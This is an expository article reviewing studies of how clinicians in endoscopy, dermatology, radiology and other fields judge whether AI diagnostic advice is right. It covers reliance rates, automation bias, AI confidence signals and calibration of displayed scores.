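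In a later study, *White Light, Magnifying Endoscopy, Endocytoscopy, and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis*, endoscopists instead judged whether early bowel cancers had grown deep into the bowel wall. High confidence again went with greater accuracy, especially when they used AI. With AI, they made fewer low-confidence diagnoses, but 81.5% of those were still correct.

### What did the AI ratings measure?

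An AUC of 0.63 for the AI's diagnoses doesn't necessarily mean that the endoscopists understood the AI. They might have rated it highly when it agreed with them, which, as explained earlier, can produce an even higher AUC without any insight into the AI.

There are signs that agreement with the AI affected how endoscopists rated its confidence. They rated it as low or very low in 36% of the 1,524 cases where their first-session diagnosis differed from the opinion they later attributed to the AI, compared with 15% of the remaining cases, nearly all of which were agreements (both percentages are calculated from the published counts). Some of this difference may reflect hard lesions, which lead to more disagreements and also make the AI's output less steady.

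Reverberi and colleagues report that the endoscopists judged the AI's confidence by how persistently it displayed the same diagnosis and how often it displayed "no prediction". The researchers compare this to noticing a colleague's hesitation. The endoscopists also had general warnings about the AI's accuracy, but these were the same for every lesion.

*Enhancing human-AI collaboration* (Introzzi, Zonca and colleagues, 2023), a later review whose authors include some of the same researchers, warns that people may be unable to predict an AI's errors if they can't see how it reaches its decisions. The two positions are compatible, because an endoscopist can notice that the software's answer keeps changing without knowing how it works. But she would lose that clue if the device displayed one fixed label with no numerical score.

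The researchers asked how confident the AI seemed, which is not quite the same as how likely it was to be right. An endoscopist might see a steady "non-adenoma" on the display, recognise an obvious adenoma, and report that the AI was very confident, although she was sure it was wrong. Her rating would not record what she knew about the diagnosis. The AUC of 0.63 could therefore understate the endoscopists' insight as well as overstate it.

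In a future experiment, researchers could ask endoscopists directly how likely the AI's diagnosis was to be right. Reverberi and colleagues have published their raw data, so others could already calculate the AUC of the existing ratings for disagreements alone.

### When did endoscopists change their minds?

Reverberi and colleagues then tested whether the endoscopists used these judgements. The next table gives the share of the 1,524 disagreements in which the endoscopist switched to the AI's diagnosis in the second session.

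| Rating | Switched, by own confidence in the first session | Switched, by judged AI reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 70.3% (64) | 27.8% (97) |
| Low | 73.8% (577) | 43.8% (457) |
| High | 66.8% (689) | 82.7% (684) |
| Very high | 59.8% (194) | 88.8% (286) |

The endoscopists switched to the AI's reading in 69% of disagreements. Their own earlier confidence made a small difference, with switching falling from 74% when it was low to 60% when it was very high. The AI's apparent confidence had a much larger effect, with switching rising from 28% to 89% as it increased. Reverberi and colleagues interpret this as endoscopists sensibly weighing the two opinions by their reliability.

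The switches might instead partly explain how the endoscopists rated the AI. They gave their final diagnosis and rated the AI in the same trial, so an endoscopist who had just adopted the AI's diagnosis had a reason to describe the AI as confident, while one who had rejected it might have remembered the AI as hesitant.

The endoscopists' ratings of the AI's reliability followed their own decisions more closely than they followed the truth. On the published counts, the ratings separated switches from refusals with a confidence AUC of about 0.75, but separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.63. This could be because some of the ratings justified decisions already made, or because endoscopists relied heavily on an imperfect clue. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking for the AI rating before the endoscopist commits to a final diagnosis, or by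 having other endoscopists rate the AI's output without making a diagnosis themselves.

An endoscopist's own confidence doesn't have this problem, because she stated it at least two weeks before she saw the AI's advice. But after that delay, she might have felt quite differently about the lesion on a second viewing, which would weaken the link between her earlier confidence and her later decision. The table therefore doesn't show that endoscopists cared more about the AI's confidence than about their own.

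Some endoscopists would also have changed their diagnoses without any advice, but how many is unknown because no group in the experiment viewed the clips twice without the AI's opinion. Low-confidence diagnoses are presumably the least stable, which might explain some of the extra switching at low confidence.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how often a second opinion matches the AI's without being influenced by it. They analysed ten datasets from medicine and other fields, including the endoscopists' data, and picked out cases in which a person and an AI disagreed. A second person who had not seen the AI's answer gave the same answer as the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. An endoscopist is more likely to repeat her own diagnosis than a stranger's, so these figures overstate how often she would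 switch to the AI's diagnosis without seeing it. Still, an endoscopist who changes her diagnosis to match the AI's may not have been persuaded by it.

### Experts and non-experts

Non-experts gained more from the AI than experts did, and they also seemed to be better at separating good advice from bad.

| Odds ratio (95% interval) | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 2.88 (2.48–3.34) | 3.20 (2.80–3.65) |
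| Accuracy | 1.15 (1.01–1.30) | 1.61 (1.44–1.79) |
| Effectiveness | 3.22 (2.64–3.93) | 3.65 (3.11–4.28) |
| Safety | 0.45 (0.37–0.54) | 0.63 (0.54–0.75) |

The experts' smaller gain in accuracy is unsurprising because they were already about as accurate as the AI. With the AI's help, the non-experts performed about as well as the experts did alone. The safety ratios are more surprising. Wrong advice cut the experts' odds of being right by a factor of about 2.2 but the non-experts' by only 1.6, although one might expect experts to be better at spotting a wrong diagnosis.

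Experts were more likely than non-experts to accept the AI's diagnosis when it wrongly labelled a lesion "adenoma". Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts were being cautious. This mistake is safer because it leads to an unnecessary removal rather than a missed adenoma. The explanation fits the experts' accuracy, since with the AI they recognised more of the adenomas but not more of the other lesions, while non-experts improved on both. If it is right, the experts may have known that the AI's "adenoma" was doubtful and accepted it anyway. Nobody was treating a patient in the experiment, but the experts could easily have carried this caution over from the clinic.

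The odds ratios could also differ without any difference in selectivity, since experts have more correct diagnoses to lose. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of the lesions that the AI gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, while a non-expert is right on 80% and 40%. Whenever either disagrees with the AI, they toss a coin to decide whether to switch to its diagnosis. The expert's effectiveness is then 2.11 and safety 0.29, compared with 2.25 and 0.38 for the non-expert. The expert looks worse on both measures, as the real experts did, even though both switch at random and at the same rate when they disagree with the AI. A fairer test of selectivity would compare how often experts and non-experts accepted right and wrong advice when they disagreed with the AI.

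Overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the experts' results. They were less confident than the non-experts in both sessions, and less confident in the AI too, so confidence doesn't always grow with seniority. Introzzi and colleagues describe a classic study that found the opposite pattern. When physicians estimated measurements of a patient's heart and circulation before a catheter test, the more experienced ones were more confident but no more accurate.

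Experts and non-experts both rated the AI's confidence slightly higher than their own on average, and in both groups the two ratings predicted whether the endoscopist or the AI was right. Reverberi and colleagues therefore conclude that judging an AI's reliability does not require expertise. This is plausible if the main clue is how steadily the software displays a label, which a novice can see as well as an expert.

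### Did the endoscopists and the AI do better together than the AI alone?

Even if an AI helps endoscopists improve their diagnoses, a hospital might ask whether the AI would do just as well without them. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use "synergy" only when the combination is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Reverberi and colleagues claim that the endoscopists and the AI achieved this. Together, the two clearly did better than the endoscopists alone, but whether they did better than the AI alone depends on how we treat cases in which the endoscopist or the AI was uncertain.

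| How to score "uncertain" | Endoscopists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| Leave it out | 81.8% (arithmetic) | 84.5% |
| As a coin toss | 81.2% (arithmetic) | 82.4% (arithmetic) |

The AI's figures in the table rely on an automatic rule for reading its output. Using the endoscopists' reading instead gives 72.9% if "uncertain" counts as wrong and 84.9% if it is left out. But the lower figure also counts the AI as wrong when an endoscopist failed to notice its opinion, so it's a poor measure of what the AI could do alone.

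None of these scoring methods is obviously right. Counting "uncertain" as wrong penalises the AI more, because it gave no definite diagnosis for about 6% of lesions, compared with 2% for the endoscopists. Leaving those lesions out favours the AI, since they are probably difficult and the endoscopists still had to diagnose most of them. The coin toss treats both alike and gives the AI a lead of about one percentage point. A hospital would probably send an uncertain polyp to the laboratory, so a fair comparison would also have to include that cost. The safest conclusion is that the average endoscopist with the AI was about as accurate as the AI alone.

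The favourable conclusion depends on a scoring choice, which matters because one of the study's authors worked for the AI group behind the device. *REAL-Colon* (Biffi, Antonelli and colleagues, 2024) lists Andrea Cherubini, the last author of the 2022 study, at Cosmo Intelligent Medical Devices. The 2022 study's researchers published their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data, which left them less room to pick favourable results afterwards. The commercial connection is more a reason to scrutinise how they describe the findings than to doubt the numbers.

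Later work from Reverberi's department suggests that synergy is hard to achieve. In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis that Reverberi supervised, Introzzi cites the colonoscopy study as an example of a team outperforming both its members. But in the thesis's experiments on visual judgements and price estimates, people with advice did better than people alone, but on average they did not do better than the best available evaluator. These tasks differ from diagnosing polyps, so the results don't contradict the colonoscopy study, but they are a reason not to expect its most favourable result elsewhere.

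### A test against a second endoscopist

Berger and colleagues used the endoscopists' data to compare AI advice with a procedure that doesn't require endoscopists to judge whether the AI is right. An endoscopist diagnoses the lesion without seeing the AI's opinion. If her diagnosis matches the AI's, it stands. If not, a second endoscopist, who also hasn't seen the AI's opinion, makes an independent diagnosis that breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues simulated this by pairing endoscopists' diagnoses from the first session.

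Among experts, the procedure was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than giving each endoscopist the AI's advice (95% interval 0.9 to 3.5). Among non-experts, the advantage was 1.1 points (−0.1 to 2.5), which could be due to chance. Across all ten datasets, the advantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, which puts the endoscopists in the lower half. They seem to have used advice fairly well compared with people doing other tasks, but the experts still did worse than they would have with an independent tie-breaker.

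Berger and colleagues think tie-breaking has a general advantage because people don't distinguish right advice from wrong well enough and because they stick to their own answers too often. Sticking to their own answers is less evident in the endoscopists, who switched in 69% of disagreements.

The comparison slightly favours the tie-breaking procedure, because it adds a second endoscopist for 20% of lesions among experts and 25% among non-experts, and some of the benefit must come from that extra person. But any benefit from practice would have helped only the endoscopists with AI advice, because the simulated procedure used diagnoses from the first session.

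## Can clinicians in other specialties tell right AI advice from wrong?

When the endoscopists disagreed with the AI about a polyp, they switched to its diagnosis 69% of the time. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists who were given an AI's opinion on skin lesions switched in only 11% of disagreements. These rates don't measure whether the clinicians switched when they should have, because they combine disagreements in which the AI was right with those in which the clinician was.

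### Two rates

Küper and colleagues use a pair of rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed under the names "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". In plainer terms:

Helpful-switch rate = wrong answers the clinician corrects after right advice ÷ all her wrong answers that met right advice

Resistance rate = right answers the clinician keeps after wrong advice ÷ all her right answers that met wrong advice

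Either rate is useless alone. A clinician who never looks at the AI has a perfect resistance rate of 100% and a helpful-switch rate of 0%, and one who always obeys it has the reverse. Someone who switches at random in 10% of disagreements will score 10% and 90%. When there are two possible diagnoses, any fixed habit of this kind gives rates that add up to 100%, so the excess over 100% measures how selective a clinician is:

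Selectivity = helpful-switch rate + resistance rate − 100%

This equals the share of right advice that she switches to minus the share of wrong advice that she switches to, counting only disagreements.

Selectivity is only indirect evidence that a clinician can judge the AI, because she could achieve it just by looking at the lesion again, as the endoscopists could. Suppose a second look gives her the right answer 70% of the time, whatever the AI displayed. She will then switch to 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, a selectivity of 40 points. The distinction should matter to a hospital that expects her to catch the AI's errors, because she will have no way to spot one on a lesion she can't diagnose herself.

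### Dermatologists who hardly moved

The dermatologists had an average of 15 years' experience. They rated each of 24 lesions by placing a slider between 0 ("definitely benign") and 100 ("definitely malign"). They then saw the AI's opinion on the same scale and could move the slider. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not that the researchers had made it misclassify five lesions. Answers from 0 to 40 counted as benign, answers from 61 to 100 counted as malignant, and anything in between counted as wrong.

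| Disagreement | Cases | Switched | Kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, dermatologist wrong | 1,384 | 139 (10.0%) | 1,245 (90.0%) |
| AI wrong, dermatologist right | 569 | 82 (14.4%) | 487 (85.6%) |

The dermatologists' resistance rate of 85.6% is weak evidence of vigilance because their helpful-switch rate was only 10.0%. The two rates add up to less than 100%, so selectivity was about −4 points, meaning that the dermatologists gave up right answers slightly more readily than they corrected wrong ones.

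The scoring may explain the minus sign. A dermatologist who has put a benign lesion at 30 is no longer scored as right if she moves 11 points towards wrong advice, whereas one who has put it at 70 must move 30 points towards right advice to be scored as right. Those who started in the middle had less far to move. Küper and colleagues also found that the dermatologists moved their sliders significantly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. But both averages round to 0.1, where 1 means adopting the AI's position completely. So the dermatologists were probably a little selective about which advice they followed, but certainly not very selective.

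Their accuracy rose by about 3 points on the lesions the AI got right and fell by about 7 on those it got wrong. Because the AI was right nearly four times as often as it was wrong, their overall accuracy still rose by 1 point, to about 65%. They would have reached 79% by copying the AI on every lesion.

The dermatologists therefore lost far more accuracy by ignoring the AI than by believing it. Those who trusted the system more made more helpful switches but resisted less of the wrong advice. Each extra point on a five-point trust scale was associated with a rate of helpful switches about 5 percentage points higher and a rate of resisting wrong advice about 7 points lower. Experience had the opposite effect, since longer-serving dermatologists trusted the system less. Neither trust nor experience helped them tell good advice from bad, although the AI was so much more accurate than they were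 that trusting it indiscriminately would still have improved their diagnoses.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Wrong advice did much more damage in a randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

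Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given unaltered recommendations and 73.3% for those given recommendations with errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 37 points on those cases. Not all physicians looked at the advice; *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, reports that about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT.

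Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm of wrong advice with the absence of the right advice that the other group had. If the physicians would have scored 80% on their own, for instance, unaltered advice would have added about 5 points per case, and missing it on half of the cases would account for about 2.5 points of the raw gap of 11.6. The trial also didn't record what each physician thought before seeing the advice, so neither of the two rates can be calculated.

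In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) argue that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. Much of the evidence fits that view. In studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, an incorrect patient history or an early suggestion from someone else also misled clinicians. To show that an AI's errors are especially persuasive, researchers would have to give some physicians the same errors under a colleague's name. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that a language model's fluent, assured prose makes its mistakes more convincing, but it found no study that tested this directly. Two studies of AI advice in general suggest the opposite, since clinicians with negative attitudes towards AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person.

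The reply, though, is more about what to call the effect than about whether physicians can detect wrong advice. Whatever the source of the errors, many of the physicians in Pakistan missed them despite 20 hours of training. The training may have reduced the harm, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

### Do experts resist better?

The largest losses come from mammography. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

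| Radiologists | Correct after right suggestions | Correct after wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did clearly better when the suggestion was wrong, but they may not have been any better at recognising wrong suggestions. Greater knowledge and less copying would be enough to explain their whole advantage. If each radiologist copied the suggestion on a fixed share of mammograms, regardless of whether it was right, and read the rest herself, the gap between the two columns would equal the share she copied. The inexperienced group's results fit a radiologist who copies 60% of the suggestions and is right on half of the mammograms she reads herself. The very experienced group's results fit one who copies 37% and is right on 72% of the rest. These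 estimates assume that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.

Experts have a less consistent advantage in other studies. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. AI helped experts and non-experts to a similar degree in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Ten studies examined what clinicians did with the advice. Experts followed it less often in five of them, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice in particular, but among the endoscopists, wrong advice lowered experts' odds of being right more than it lowered non-experts'.

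Only 13 of the 45 studies in the review analysed right and wrong advice separately. These often found that wrong advice made clinicians less accurate, and two found that clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice. Jackson and colleagues take the lower agreement as a sign of some resilience, but a clinician who is usually right would show the same pattern without ever looking at the AI. If she is right on 80% of cases and there are two possible answers, she will agree with right advice 80% of the time and with wrong advice 20% of the time. Somewhat better evidence that clinicians can tell right advice from wrong comes from two studies in which they rated right advice as more useful, and from some in which wrong advice reduced their trust in the system or their confidence in their decisions. But they could have reacted this way just because they noticed that the AI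 disagreed with them.

### Four specialties compared

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same set of measures to four experiments in which clinicians answered, saw an AI's opinion and answered again. It reports resistance to right and wrong advice as odds ratios. The table converts these into approximate, rounded values for the two rates.

| Task | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Helpful-switch rate | Resistance rate | Selectivity (points) |
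|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 15% | 98% | 13 |
| Bowel disease in endoscopic videos | 274 | 80% | 35% | 80% | 15 |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 21 | 70% | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 7 | 78% | 80% | 85% | 65 |

Unlike the dermatologists, all four groups switched noticeably more often to right advice than to wrong advice. Switching rates varied far more between groups for right advice than for wrong advice.

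Some of that variation is reasonable. The radiologists who read the knee scans were right 79% of the time on their own, almost exactly as often as the AI, so they had no general reason to prefer its answer to theirs. The doctors who read ECGs were right 56% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI, and they switched to its answer more often. A clinician who knows roughly how her accuracy compares with the AI's can decide how readily to switch in general, without any insight into particular cases.

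The kind of task may also matter. Once someone has pointed to a fracture on an X-ray, an orthopaedist can look at that spot and perhaps see it, or dismiss the suggestion if the bone is intact. When advice is this easy to check, clinicians can be selective without having to judge the AI. Looking again is less likely to settle whether a mole is malignant, which might be why the dermatologists did so poorly. This is a guess, however, and the X-ray result is fragile because it rests on only 84 decisions, from seven orthopaedists who read 12 images each. In most of those decisions, the orthopaedist and the AI presumably agreed from the start. The orthopaedists and the ECG readers also saw an explanation with every answer, while the radiologists saw one for half of the scans.

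Campagner and colleagues also combine everything into a single score for appropriate reliance, on which the orthopaedists do worse (0.46) than the endoscopy group (0.51). They do worse because a correct answer that the clinician and the AI agree on counts as a success only if the clinician's confidence rises. An orthopaedist who was right and already completely sure can't become surer, so her case counts as a failure to benefit from the AI. The two separate rates are easier to interpret than this combined score.

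### Asking physicians whether the AI is right

All of these studies infer insight from what clinicians did. For *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu asked physicians directly whether the AI was right. In 2023 they gave 20 physicians at a Japanese university written cases based on real patients' records. The patients had answered questions on a tablet, and software called AI Monshin had used their answers to produce a medical history and a list of 10 possible diagnoses. Each physician had three minutes to read each of 20 cases and suggest up to three diagnoses. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they believed the final diagnosis was on the AI's list, which it was in exactly half of the cases.

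| | Diagnosis on the list | Diagnosis not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physician said it was | 87 | 64 |
| Physician said it wasn't | 13 | 36 |

These physicians were right in 123 of 200 judgements (61.5%), whereas answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. They usually accepted adequate lists, but they also approved nearly two-thirds of the inadequate ones. If their answers are treated as a two-level rating, the confidence AUC is about 0.62, close to the 0.63 for the endoscopists' ratings of their AI.

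The physicians who judged each list also overestimated the software's overall accuracy. Asked afterwards how accurate they expected it to be, they gave an average of 72.5%, according to the researchers. The list had contained the final diagnosis in 45.1% of the 381 patient records from which the researchers drew the cases. The overestimate was probably somewhat smaller than reported, because the published breakdown of the 10 answers implies an average of at most 68%. Physicians who had not had to judge each list gave an average of 45%, but with 10 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

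Having to judge the list didn't improve diagnosis. Physicians who judged it were right on 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, again a difference that chance could explain. Among those who judged the list, diagnostic accuracy was 54.5% when they judged it correctly and 20.8% when they didn't. The researchers suggest that better judgement of the AI might therefore lead to better diagnoses. The link could just as well run the other way, since a physician who recognises the disease only has to check whether its name is on the list. As with selectivity, even asking physicians directly about the AI doesn't separate insight into the AI from knowledge of the case, unless researchers look at the cases in which the physician's own diagnosis was wrong.

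### Learning from outcomes that an AI is wrong

Feedback might have helped the Japanese physicians, who were not told how the cases had turned out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians can learn from patients' outcomes that an AI's labels are worthless. They used an online platform to recruit people who worked as doctors, and showed each of them 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. A patient's chance of recovery did not depend on the label.

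| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share treated, "high" and "low" | 89% and 56% | 78% and 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high" and "low" | 69.5 and 51 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| True effectiveness, both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated the "high" patients much more often and, at the end, still thought the drug worked better in them. In the second experiment, they also thought a useless drug had a substantial effect.

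The physicians can be partly excused for the first result, because acting on the labels made the labels look accurate. Since they gave an effective drug to more of the "high" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the "low" group. To discover the error, a physician had to leave out the untreated patients and compare the treated ones, on average about 27 in the "high" group and 17 in the "low" group. With numbers that small, the two recovery rates would differ by 10 percentage points or more about half the time by chance alone. A physician who believed the AI at the start could reasonably have still believed it to some extent at the end.

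The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment, because they had a fair comparison. The average physician treated about 11 of the "low" patients and left 19 untreated, and both groups recovered equally often, but she still judged the drug to be moderately effective.

These physicians had no symptoms or test results, and Vinas and colleagues note that they probably assumed someone had validated the system. In a clinic, they would have had their own view of each patient. The experiments also concerned the response to a drug, and the labels were never informative, so there was no right advice to separate from wrong. But the physicians got quicker and more complete feedback than they would on any ward, since every patient had an outcome, treated or not. If physicians find it this hard to learn that an AI is wrong in general, they are unlikely to learn from ordinary experience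 which patients it is wrong about.

### Why the same behaviour helps in one study and hurts in another

The researchers in most of these experiments decided how often the AI would be wrong, and that choice strongly affects the results. Whether advice helps depends on the two rates and on how often each of them comes into play:

Change in accuracy = share of cases where only the AI is right × helpful-switch rate − share where only the clinician is right × (100% − resistance rate)

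Suppose a clinician is right on 80% of cases and has both rates at 60%, which makes her somewhat selective. Suppose also that there are two possible diagnoses and that her errors are independent of the AI's.

| AI accuracy | Only the AI is right | Only the clinician is right | Her accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% of cases | 4% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 83.2% |
| 70% | 14% | 24% | 78.8% |

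She treats the advice the same way each time, but gains nearly 10 points with the best system and loses a point with the worst. She would do even better with the 95% system if she always copied its answer. Being selective raises her accuracy above both her unaided accuracy and the AI's only in the middle row, where those two are equal.

In the trial in Pakistan, half of the altered group's recommendations contained errors. If only one case in 20 had contained an error, a loss of 37 points on those cases would have lowered the average by about 2 points. The danger in practice could still be large, because physicians who meet an error once a month may be less watchful than those who meet one every other case, and the patient in each affected case still bears the full harm.

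The results also depend on whether clinicians commit to a judgment before seeing the advice. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an informatics researcher named Xu describes work in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. They deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. The other results loosely fit this pattern. The dermatologists had just placed their own sliders when the AI's opinion appeared, and they barely moved them, whereas the endoscopists had recorded their unaided diagnoses at least two weeks before they saw the AI's.

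But answering first doesn't guarantee that clinicians will be selective. All four groups in the comparison by Campagner and colleagues answered first, and their helpful-switch rates ranged from about 15% to about 80%. A clinician who answers first may catch more of the AI's errors because she has thought about the case, or she may just find it harder to back down, in which case she will also reject more of its right answers. The usual way of measuring the two rates requires a first answer, so they may be of little use for judging clinicians who see the AI's opinion before forming their own.

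## Which signs do people use to judge an AI's answer, and are they reliable?

A clinician who can't check an AI's answer on the spot has to rely on signs, such as whether the AI agrees with her or how convincing its explanation is. A sign helps her judge whether an answer is correct if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones, but people can also respond strongly to signs that don't help them tell the two apart.

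### How people attribute confidence to machines

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how people judge the confidence of others. In the first, 113 online participants watched an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as a person in some blocks and as a robot in others, but generated both agents' behaviour in the same way.

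Observers thought the agent was more confident when the pattern was easier to see, when it answered quickly and when it was right. Nobody told them which choices were right, so they had to work that out from the images. They also rated the machine as more confident than the person in every such experiment except one on recognising emotions.

| What the agent judged | Machine's rated confidence | Person's rated confidence |
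|---|---|---|
| Faint patterns (robot with human-like timing) | 54 | 46 |
| Faint patterns (robot with machine-like timing) | 64 | 52 |
| Faint patterns ("computer algorithm") | 57 | 48 |
| Which of two countries has more people | 63 | 59 |
| Emotions in faces | 70 | 70 |

Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people see a computer as more confident on tasks they expect it to do well. To test this, they showed participants two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%, and told them whether each answer was correct. In a second phase, both algorithms were right 65% of the time and participants got no feedback. Participants still rated the algorithm that had been more accurate as more confident, at 59 compared with 55.

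The researchers call the machine's advantage an illusion of confidence, but the last result is partly reasonable. People who have watched one algorithm do better have grounds to expect more of it, at least until they have seen enough new answers to change their minds. If the illusion raised every estimate equally, it would harm only calibration. But observers in the first experiment took less account of difficulty when they thought they were watching a robot, which is more worrying because it could harm discrimination.

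Observers with more insight into their own choices were no better at making fine distinctions about the other agents' confidence (correlation −0.06). The observers weren't making medical decisions, but the result suggests that a clinician who knows when to doubt her own diagnosis won't necessarily know when to doubt an AI's.

### Agreement with one's own view

As explained earlier, an AI's diagnosis is more likely to be right if it matches one the endoscopist reached independently. In *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025) studied a rule that relies on this. Under the rule, a diagnosis by eye replaces laboratory examination of a polyp of 5 mm or less only when the endoscopist and the AI agree.

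Agreement between an endoscopist and an AI is stronger evidence that a diagnosis is right if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the endoscopist and the AI are each right on 80 of 100 polyps.

| Polyps that both get wrong | Polyps on which they agree | Share of agreements that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 68 | 94% |
| 12 | 84 | 86% |
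| 20 | 100 | 80% |

In the last row, the AI's agreement is no evidence that she is right, because the AI makes exactly the errors she does. In practice, a doctor's errors and an AI's will overlap to some extent, since a polyp that looks like something else may mislead both. They may also overlap because the AI learned from doctors. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), Hanhart and Zohar point out that developers train diagnostic systems on images that experts have labelled, so the experts' disagreements and uncertainties become part of the training data.

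Agreement is also weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct if a clinician saw the AI's answer before forming her own. Some of the agreement will then come from the AI's influence on her, and she may mistake one opinion for two independent ones.

### How hard the case looks

The difficulty a clinician has with a case is a useful sign of whether the AI's answer is correct when the cause affects them both. For example, a blurred image hides the same details from both. But a case can be easy for one and hard for the other, which makes difficulty a less reliable sign.

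Readers can't infer an AI's chance of being right from the case alone, because different AI set-ups can have very different accuracy on the same cases. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on an August 2026 study by Jiyoung Song's team in Seoul, in which ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with advice from language models. ChatGPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right on 76% of the cases, while ChatGPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right on 27%. The set-ups differed in both the model and the input, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

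Hanhart and Zohar argue that an AI's errors are concentrated among kinds of patients who were scarce in its training data. Such a patient may look ordinary to a doctor who sees many like him. Colombatto and Fleming cite evidence that some models become more confident as tasks get harder, whereas people usually become less confident.

### Steadiness and speed

The endoscopists in the experiment by Reverberi and colleagues judged the AI partly by whether its label flickered. Successive video frames show the polyp from slightly different angles. If such a small difference changes the label, the image is probably close to the system's dividing line between diagnoses, where mistakes are more likely, so flickering is a reasonable sign to use.

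A steady label is weaker evidence that the AI is right, because repeated frames of one polyp are not independent tests. Whatever caused an error in the first frame may still be visible in the last. A developer could also steady the display by averaging over several frames, which would remove some of the flicker without necessarily removing the errors.

Speed is even easier to misread. People tend to answer faster when they are sure, and Colombatto and Fleming's observers took faster answers as a sign of confidence, more so for the robot than for the person. This was reasonable in their first experiment, because the researchers had modelled the robot's response times on those of real people. But a medical AI may take the same time over every image, or slow down because the hospital's network is busy.

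### A displayed score

An AI's raw score of 0.94 may not mean that its answer has a 94% chance of being right, even though it looks like a probability. To calibrate the scores, developers compare them with known diagnoses in a set of test cases and adjust them until about 94% of the answers scored 0.94 are right. Doctors can then read the score as a probability for patients and equipment like those in the test set.

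Even there, the score can be wrong for a subgroup. Suppose the test cases come from two makes of scanner, and the AI gives 1,000 of its answers a score of 0.94.

| Scanner | Answers scored 0.94 | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| B | 100 | 67 | 67% |
| Both | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

The score is perfectly calibrated overall, but at a hospital that has only scanner B, a third of these answers will be wrong. The same could happen with a group of patients whose skin colour, age or disease was rare in the test set. Developers would find the problem only if they checked each group separately.

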